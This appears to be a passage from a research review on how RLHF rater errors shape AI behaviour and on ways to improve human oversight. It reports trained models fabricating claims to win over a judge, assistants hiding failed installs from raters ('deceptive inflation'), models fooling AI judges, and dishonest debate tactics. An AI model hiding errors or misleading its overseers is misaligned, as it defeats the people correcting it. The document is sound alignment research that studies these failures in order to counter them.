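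Rewarding persuasion directly has a larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical criminal cases and rewarded them almost entirely for moving an AI juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. These fabrications became easier for a model to recognise when it was asked about them separately, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators found the trained models' errors harder to spot. Training seems to reinforce whatever the judge fails to penalise, whether or not it is subtle.

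*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off between approval and honesty. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the top rating from evaluators rose substantially, to more than 80%. But in a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and did more paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

### Harder to check without any ratings

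Training can make answers harder to check even when human ratings play no part in the reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers rewarded a model only for getting school maths problems right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. When the researchers also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, people could judge them about as well as before training, though the model was somewhat less accurate than when rewarded only for correctness.

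The errors that remain after training may also be harder to spot because training removed the easy ones. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied models that answer questions about images. They separated errors that people readily notice, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, from those people often miss, such as getting the material of a boat wrong. For one model, their accuracy figures imply that ordinary training on correct answers removed 58% of the obvious errors but only 36% of the easily missed ones. The average remaining error would then be harder to detect even if no individual error had become more persuasive. This effect can't explain Wen and colleagues' reading result with the Chatbot Arena reward, because accuracy didn't improve there and the comparison covered the same questions before and after training.

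Pang and colleagues addressed the imbalance by penalizing errors more heavily on questions that fewer people had judged correctly. Accuracy on the elusive questions rose by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Ten people then judged image descriptions containing errors, without knowing which model had written them. They caught 70% of the original model's errors, and they caught a larger share, more quickly, when the model had been trained with the new penalty.

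## Can rater error be separated from what raters want?

Because Pang and colleagues knew the right answers, they could penalise the errors people tend to miss. Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so a developer can't tell from the ratings which part of a rater's choice is error and should be subtracted.

Suppose a rater compares many pairs of equally accurate answers and picks the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, length is then worth 0.405 points. Some of that may be the value $v$ that the rater places on extra detail, and some may be the amount $b$ by which length misleads them:

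$$v + b = 0.405$$

| The rater | $v$ | $b$ | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values detail and judges it well | 0.405 | 0 | Write longer answers |
| Doesn't care about detail but falls for length | 0 | 0.405 | Ignore length |
| Prefers short answers but falls badly for length | −0.405 | 0.81 | Write shorter answers |

All three rows predict exactly the same choices. A million more comparisons would fix the total more precisely and still leave the split open.

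### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. Their argument also applies to ratings, since a rating is a choice.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. If $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every situation, then a pair fits when

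$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$. One such planner ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Observing more behaviour can't help identify the reward function, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows $\pi$ completely. Whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and by which the AI falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

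When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair that fits must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts as they do. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.

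A sensible account of a person needs more information than the absurd ones do. For example, irrelevant numbers tend to shift people's estimates, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible accounts longer, but they call the claim a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible".

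A goal and its exact opposite are provably about equally simple, given a programming language in which basic operations are short. Adding a minus sign to both the goal and the planner turns a description of someone pursuing $R$ well into a description of the same behavior as pursuing $-R$ as badly as possible. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether our rater likes or hates long answers.

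### The "easy" version of the problem

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a developer who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

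Christiano's reason is that machine learning improves by predicting better, and a perfect prediction of a person includes the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, an AI needs a model of their errors so that it can identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

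He also suspects that there may be no right answer. He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but would more likely show that the question was badly posed. This seems plausible for some ratings. Someone who enjoys praise for a business plan, but would also have wanted a warning, may not have had a settled preference between the two when they gave their rating.

### What can break the tie

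People routinely distinguish mistakes from preferences. If a friend boards a train going the wrong way, we assume they misread the board, not that they wanted to go to another city. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who agree about one another's mistakes must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal and as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that the rest could be inferred from a small set of these assumptions and enough data.

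RLHF already relies on such an assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people more often choose what they value more, which rules out a rater who always picks the answer they consider worse. But it also treats every consistent tendency in the ratings as a preference, so it would attribute the whole 0.405 to the value raters place on detail.

Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that his cards are stronger. She would call in either case. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she was calculating from the cards or judging from Bob's play. With a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what her brain signals represent.

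A more practical option is to change the conditions and ask the rater to choose again. Developers could give the rater more time, or point out that the last three paragraphs of the longer answer repeat the first. If the rater switches to the shorter answer, length had probably misled them. This method assumes that an informed second choice is closer to what the rater wants. Most people would accept that assumption, but the ratings can't establish it. The penalty for agreeing and the correction for length also depended on knowledge from outside the ratings.

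Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act nearly rationally and a simple error model is good enough. He doesn't expect this to extend to designing a city or running a company. A commenter on his post suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, an AI should protect their ability to choose for themselves instead of maximising its guess at what they want. This avoids some of the problem but sometimes gives people less of what they want.

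### The usual model of rater error

Research on learning from human choices mostly uses an error model called Boltzmann rationality. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

This $\beta$ is the rater's reliability and is unrelated to the penalty for drift. If answer A is worth one point more than answer B, a rater with $\beta$ at 1 picks A 73% of the time. At 5 they almost always pick A, and at 0.1 they choose almost at random.

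For any positive $\beta$, the model assumes that raters choose the better answer more than half the time, so it allows for careless raters but not for raters who tend to choose the worse answer. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing what the model assumes raters believe they are comparing, and by letting $\beta$ vary from one rating to the next.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

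Lang and colleagues took the first approach for raters who read a log and have to guess at the rest. They assume that the rater scores each log by the average value of the events that might have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Call this apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}$ and the true value $G$. For any course of events, the rater's errors are

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

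so $E^{+}$ is how much the rater overestimates the work and $E^{-}$ how much they underestimate it. Averaging over everything an assistant does gives its typical errors.

Ordinary RLHF trains an assistant to do work that looks good to the rater. Lang and colleagues compare the assistant that looks best with the one that is best, and define two ways training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the trained assistant looks better than the best one, and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the trained assistant less than the best one, but the trained assistant does worse work because it gives up real value to make a good impression. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaving no time to plan the next step.

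They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and the two assistants differ in both true and apparent value, the trained one must show at least one of these faults. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Training for appearances raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows, which can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

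Their software example shows both faults. An assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The drivers alone are worth 1 point, and both packages are worth 11. A failed attempt at CUDA lowers the total to −4 if the error is visible and to −5 if the assistant hid it. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

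| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater values it at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore has the highest apparent value, so RLHF selects it, a result called deceptive inflation. For openness to appear better, the rater would have to believe that the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six whenever the log is silent, which requires a lot of suspicion.

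Suspicion also has a downside. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, and that the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The rater then values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at its true value of −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is overjustification, in which the assistant tries an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

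### When the true reward can't be recovered

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could try to work backwards from the ratings to the true values. Lang and colleagues prove how far this can get. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of the rater's beliefs, which gives the probability of each course of events for each possible log. The rater's choices depend on $G$ only through $\mathbf{B}G$, the values averaged over those beliefs. Another set of values $\tilde{G}$ therefore explains the choices equally well whenever

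$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a pattern of values that the environment allows. The constant is harmless because it raises every option equally. If some $G'$ other than zero satisfies the equation, unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs still can't identify the true reward.

In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, a developer can learn only the average value of the two successes from their ratings. Both successes are truly worth 10, but the ratings would be identical if a success without hiding were worth 0 and one with hiding were worth 20. A developer who inferred those values instead would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

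Lang and colleagues tried the correction with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. Learning that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three and failed in the fourth, which is the case in the table above. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine the answer there either. They also prove that when the ratings do determine the true values, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a limited mistake about the values.

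The correction used a table of beliefs that the researchers had written themselves. Nobody has such a table for a real person, and people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced a log.

### Crediting the rating to what the rater believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) make the idea more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of features. They propose attributing each rating to what the rater believed the AI had done. When raters approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, their ratings were good evidence that people like grasping. The mistake was to treat those ratings as approval of holding a hand in front of the camera.

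In one of their examples, a person rates computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether it works. The rater misses a security flaw in one block. If the rater doesn't notice a security flaw in any other block either, the ratings contain no information about how the rater feels about such flaws, and a reward function that favours insecure code fits the ratings as well as any other.

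If the rater gave 1 to the block whose flaw they missed, seeing only working code, and gives −4 to another block in which they spot a flaw, then a flaw must be worth −5 to them. The first block should therefore have scored −4. The developer can correct the mistaken score without asking the rater to look again.

The calculation only works if the developer knows that the block has a flaw and that the rater didn't see it. Lang and Forré use what they call covering so that the developer doesn't need exact knowledge. A model of the rater covers the true one if, for any values the rater might hold, it can reproduce both the ratings and the correct scores. If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the developer can use it in place of the true one. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a developer who allows for more kinds of belief may need more ratings to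 resolve it.

They propose building such models from large general-purpose AI models, whose internal activity may already represent many of the features people care about. Knowledge of the rater's errors would then come from how another AI represents what people notice and miss. The proposal is preliminary, and the work is theoretical.

This approach suits errors that come from false beliefs. If a rater prefers long answers because they wrongly take length as a sign of careful research, a model could represent that belief. But a rater who just enjoys hearing that they were right in a quarrel may have no false belief about the reply, so accounting for their beliefs would leave the rating unchanged.

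### Giving less weight to suspect ratings

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the rater's beliefs alone and change $\beta$. They ask an AI judge how likely it is that a known psychological bias influenced each choice. If the judge's estimate is $D$, the choice gets the reliability

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

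$\theta$ is the estimated chance of bias at which a rating loses half its weight, and $k$ is how sharply the weight falls around that level. In the paper's main experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. A rating with a 20% chance of bias then keeps more than 99% of its weight, and one with a 60% chance keeps about 0.25%. In practice this nearly deletes the suspect ratings, treating them as uninformative and never as evidence for the opposite choice.

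The judge assesses the rater's answer as well as whether the question is a trap. A well-known trap describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, though it can't be more likely than the first. A rater who answers correctly gives unusually good evidence, which the method keeps. When the researchers based the weights only on whether the question was a trap, the benefit disappeared.

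For the main experiment, they used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the raters, usually with three biased ratings for every correct one. They trained a reward model on these ratings, then used it to train Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Before this training, Mistral chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

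| Biased ratings for each correct one | Sound answers, ordinary training | Sound answers, reweighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column clearly shows amplification. With three biased ratings to every correct one, the simulated raters were right 25% of the time, and the model trained on their ratings in the ordinary way was right less than 2% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ equally for every rating made no real difference, because this rescales the scores without changing which answer scores highest.

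Reweighting helped a great deal, and the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness didn't fall significantly. On a second, much smaller set of questions, the reweighted model scored 49.2%, against about 10% for the model trained the ordinary way. With only 21 test questions, the reweighted model's advantage over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

Horter and colleagues' claim that the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias" seems too generous. In the main experiment, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. They also chose $k$ and $\theta$ by checking against known answers.

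The top row of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from the judge. With one biased rating for each correct one, the ratings contain no information about which answer is sound, yet the model still reached 82.7%, almost the same as the judge's own accuracy of 82.2%. Adding more biased ratings made the result worse. A developer might have done as well by discarding the ratings and training on the judge's verdicts, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Real raters are often right, so their ratings should add something, but simulated ratings can't show how much.

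Reweighting also helped more with individual biases when the judge was more accurate. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point where the judge was less than 55% accurate. The researchers also added noise until the judge was right only 57% of the time, and calculated that the weights would still do slightly more good than harm, but they didn't retrain a model on those weights.

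So the method moves the problem from the raters to the judge. This can help, since recognising a familiar fallacy may be easier than avoiding it, and a developer can test a judge on questions with known answers. It helps less when the judge shares the raters' bias, and a judge trained on human ratings may well not treat a confident tone as a fault.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the danger when an AI has power over people as well as a theory of their mistakes. An AI that aims to satisfy what an irrational person really wants can often do better by taking the decision away from that person.

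The defence works for the Linda problem because probability theory determines the correct answer, whatever the rater thinks. It is much weaker when a rater prefers a warm reply about a quarrel with a friend, because no theorem determines how much warmth is too much.

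## Making the ratings better: rater conditions, disagreement and help from AI

Developers often don't know how raters went wrong, which they need to know to correct the ratings afterward. They can also try to collect better ratings by choosing raters more carefully, improving their working conditions or giving them an AI to help check answers. To tell whether this works, developers need to measure the quality of the ratings, and a common measure is how often raters agree.

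### How often raters agree

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate comparisons automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 pairs and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%.

OpenAI chose its first group of raters partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Agreement below 75% counted against an applicant, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The paper describes such raters as extensions of the designers, used to apply the designers' judgement to more answers. On that view, a rater who disagrees with the researchers has made a mistake. But if the researchers are wrong about something, screening for agreement will favour raters who are wrong in the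 same way.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the link between agreement and accuracy can be. Suppose two raters judge a pair independently, and each has a probability $q$ of picking the better answer. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 73% fits raters who are right 84% of the time, but it also fits raters who are right 16% of the time, because the formula gives the same result when right and wrong are swapped. The formula also assumes that raters judge independently, which isn't true if they share a shortcut. If they all pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, they always agree but are wrong in 30% of pairs.

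In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how well agreement between people tracks accuracy. They had three people answer each of several thousand questions with known answers. When they compared a question the group got right with one it got wrong, agreement was higher on the one it got right about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. On some puzzles, two of the three people gave the same wrong answer, marking every part "unknown".

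AI labellers agree with one another more often than people do, and in *TaP* they agreed on over 90% of pairs. Some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to fail on the same questions, and that their failures overlapped less with those of the human groups.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. By the formula above, someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would agree with their own earlier choice 68% of the time. Two such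 people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so raters can disagree even when they want the same things.

Strong preferences were more consistent. When people had first called an answer much better, they preferred the same answer again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models.

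If people's ratings vary randomly around a settled preference, collecting more ratings will average out the variation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some raters have no such preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer a few months later. They call these answers non-attitudes.

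The team searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. These made up 20% of the matching pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant saw an assistant answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave the highest possible harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and the lowest to a reworded version.

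PRISM participants saw replies from several models side by side, so they might have given the same greeting a low score when it appeared next to a better reply. The differences in their scores therefore aren't all signs that they had no real opinion. The reactor example is harder to explain. Across three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, about one in six PluriHarms ratings differed by more than 30 points.

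The less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Training on everyone's ratings would therefore produce a more permissive assistant than training only on ratings from the more consistent raters.

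That figure needs some caution because removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. Part of the link between consistency and severity may also be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by this measure. There is no answer key for how harmful a request is, so the more consistent raters may be no closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

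They found almost nothing in people's backgrounds or beliefs that predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. The developer would have to repeat some items, perhaps reworded or in a different order, and see whose answers change. This is affordable on a small share of the data. But it wouldn't catch the biases that worry Yudkowsky, because a rater who always falls for a confident tone would still answer consistently.

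### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's judgement may also shift during the working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strain shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction. They expect strained raters to favour replies that open with sympathy, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice.

Most of the evidence that raters work under strain comes from related jobs. Reporters and researchers have documented that content moderators and people who label unsafe text see violent material, handle high daily volumes and get little psychological support. Much less is public about the people who compare chatbot answers. They may also do those other jobs, or they may see prompts about abuse and self-harm in the comparisons themselves.

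A company with full records could look for the effect directly. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preferences should drift over a session, and drift more after a run of distressing prompts, even when the topic and instructions stay the same. If they don't, the hypothesis loses much of its support.

Outsiders rarely have those records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished assistants. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures features such as how soon the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validation to advice. An assistant that has learned from strained raters should differ from others mainly on the distressing prompts, while one that its developer has simply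 made warmer should be warmer on all of them.

Nobody has yet tested this on data. The paper sets out a pilot on three successive versions of one open model, Tülu 3, but the pilot can only show whether the measurements work. GPT-4o judged the new comparisons for that model's preference training, so no tired human raters were involved. Even a clear difference between two commercial assistants could come from a deliberate choice about tone. A convincing test would need a company's records, or an experiment in which the same people rate the same answers when fresh and when tired.

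Strain would be one of the shared blind spots that Ziegler and colleagues warned about, because a reward model that had learned how strain affects ratings would score better when tested against other ratings from the same workforce. Shorter shifts and better support could then improve the data as well as the job.

### Five limits on human supervision

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities have tried to put problems like these in order. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, which I gloss here with examples from the evidence on ratings:

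1. Biased and context-sensitive judgement, as when a confident tone hides an error.
2. Plural and contested values, as when raters disagree about how blunt an assistant should be.
3. Limited attention and throughput, since a person can read only so many answers carefully.
4. Limited counterfactual reasoning, since a rater who sees one course of action has to imagine how another would have gone.
5. Expertise-limited verification, as when a rater can't tell whether a program works.

 

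They argue that people's judgements enter at every stage of building an aligned AI. People select training data, say which answers they prefer, audit the finished system and monitor it while it works. Yet developers know little about the psychology of these judgements. They see the central task as improving the judgements so that they stay reliable as AI systems produce more work and fewer people are able to check it.

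In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by an overlapping group, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that an irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer, and that people often stop looking once they find something acceptable. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades but have rarely tested them on people judging open-ended text. The proposal also raises the question of how talking to AI changes what people value, which would mean that the values AI is meant to match shift as people use it.

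The Alignment Forum post *Human AI complementarity* argues that people can't drop out of the process entirely, because something counts as a human value only if people hold it, so someone has to confirm that people would endorse an AI's action. The argument holds for values but not for facts, since a proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone thinks of it.

It seems fair to call alignment largely a human problem when describing where ratings go wrong. That description applies less to Wentworth's worry that an AI trained on flawless ratings might still learn to pursue high ratings for their own sake.

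Remedies for the five limits can also conflict. Giving raters more time per answer helps them pay attention but reduces the number of ratings, and it doesn't resolve disagreements about values. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists experiments that could settle some of the trade-offs, including whether developers should give confident ratings more weight, whether raters should discuss an answer before scoring it, and how long they should spend on each one. These questions are still mostly open. Giving more weight to confident ratings would probably make the data more consistent, judging by the people who re-rated answers after three days, but consistent ratings can still be wrong.

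### When an AI helps the rater

AI help is the remedy with the most evidence. Shi and colleagues tested it on tasks similar to those of someone supervising an AI, such as judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, with three answers per question under each of three conditions.

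In one condition, people worked alone. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without showing its confidence. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered the parts it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person. In each condition, the majority answer among the three people counted as the group's answer.

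Working alone, the groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Those figures are close partly because the researchers wanted tasks that people and AI both find hard, and kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. But the groups and Sonnet made different mistakes. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

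Pairing a model with a second AI was less useful than pairing it with people. On the questions that the team set aside for testing, perfect choices between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people. The human groups were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

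With AI help, much of that advantage disappeared. The table compares each kind of help with the same model's own answers.

| Kind of help | Group accuracy overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet lists possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Gemini splits up the question | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Human raters add the most where the AI is wrong, because they may be the only check on its errors. Working alone, the groups correctly answered about 500 of the questions that Sonnet missed, but with Sonnet's help they answered about 280. If a developer trained on the assisted judgements, it would reward more of the AI's own errors, and the next model would learn that they were correct. A developer who looked only at the overall column could miss this problem and might well adopt Gemini's method,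 which raised accuracy by two points.

(Even without help, the groups missed nearly two-thirds of the questions that the AI got wrong. Protecting raters from bad advice would therefore leave most of the errors in place.)

In the safety tasks, AI help made people better at approving safe plans but worse at rejecting dangerous ones. Without AI help, groups correctly judged detailed plans for a robot to do something unsafe 89.7% of the time. That fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's method.

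### Why people followed the AI

Sonnet's list often included the right answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better, though these questions were also hard.

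In one deception question, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone correctly labeled the second message deceptive. Sonnet's reason for the wrong answer was a flat statement that the chatbot had told the truth, while its reason for the right answer began with "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw the list of reasons chose the wrong answer. The researchers had hidden Sonnet's ranking of the answers, but the wording probably revealed it.

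Gemini's method was meant to leave people the parts that the AI couldn't do. But on a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in most sessions, so people were mainly reviewing its work. People can feel they are being thorough when they check an argument step by step, even if the AI supplied every step.

AI help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. People working alone did badly on these questions, while Sonnet and Gemini did much better, so following the AI could help a lot with little risk of overriding good human judgement.

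### What the comparison leaves open

Shi and colleagues call their results observational. Different people took part in each condition, in separate recruitment rounds, and the records don't show whether they were assigned at random. Group sizes were also uneven. For example, 11 people worked alone on the robot questions, while 43 used Gemini's method. Each kind of help used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

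Small faults in the data can easily distort a comparison like this. On one dataset, the team's software at first discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had formatted them differently, but almost none of the answers from Gemini's method. This caused most of the method's apparent advantage on that dataset, until the researchers found the fault and recovered the answers.

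If people copied the AI, their accuracy would fall where it was wrong and rise where it was right, which is what happened. A difference between the groups of people could explain a change in overall accuracy, but it explains this pattern less easily, since less able raters would normally do worse on both. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the AI answers in the comparison came from separate runs. On some factual questions those runs had web search and the AI helpers didn't, so people didn't always see the mistake that the study counted against the AI. Nobody trained a model on the answers either.

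One way to avoid the copying is to have people answer alone, then have a person or a rule choose between their answer and the AI's. The obvious rules did badly. The team tried 260 setups, mostly relying on how confident the person and the AI were. Even with the best rule for each setup, the combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using whichever source was better overall.

### Critics and debate

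Other kinds of help have done better. In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code to help people judge it. Reviewers who used it outperformed those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer that weren't there. Shi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that people working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone.

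In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In a 2023 experiment with human debaters, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. A 2024 study with AI debaters reported that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help.

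Both experiments hid the story from the judge, and Shi and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. An earlier study found that a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions. The need for a knowledge gap may not limit debate's use in training much, because a rater facing a long program or a technical proof is often in the same position as a judge who can't read the story.

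Debate also differs from Sonnet's list because one side is trying to win the argument for the right answer, whereas a single model wrote all the reasons on the list and favoured one of them. This difference may be important. Kenton and colleagues, whose maths assistant learned to fool its AI judge, found that training with debate reduced the problem. It is not yet known whether human raters would benefit in the same way.

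A dishonest debater can win by using ambiguous wording to escape refutation, or by building a long argument whose flaw nobody can find in time. AISI describes both tactics in early experiments at OpenAI. Letting a debater cross-examine the opponent was meant to stop the ambiguity, but later experiments with people have left it out. Theorists have proposed a new form of debate to deal with the long arguments, and AISI's agenda lists it as untested.

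*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a different problem, arguing that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that rest on a shared assumption. Suppose ten studies suggest that an AI is safe, but all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption. A judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if each study survives a debate of its own.

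### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI can also help without recommending an answer. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues suggest trying this on their own tasks, and also asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice. The second idea fits with *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which reports that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own.

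Evidence can also mislead, since whoever selects it decides what the rater sees. But unlike a verdict alone, a quotation or a failed test gives the rater something to check.

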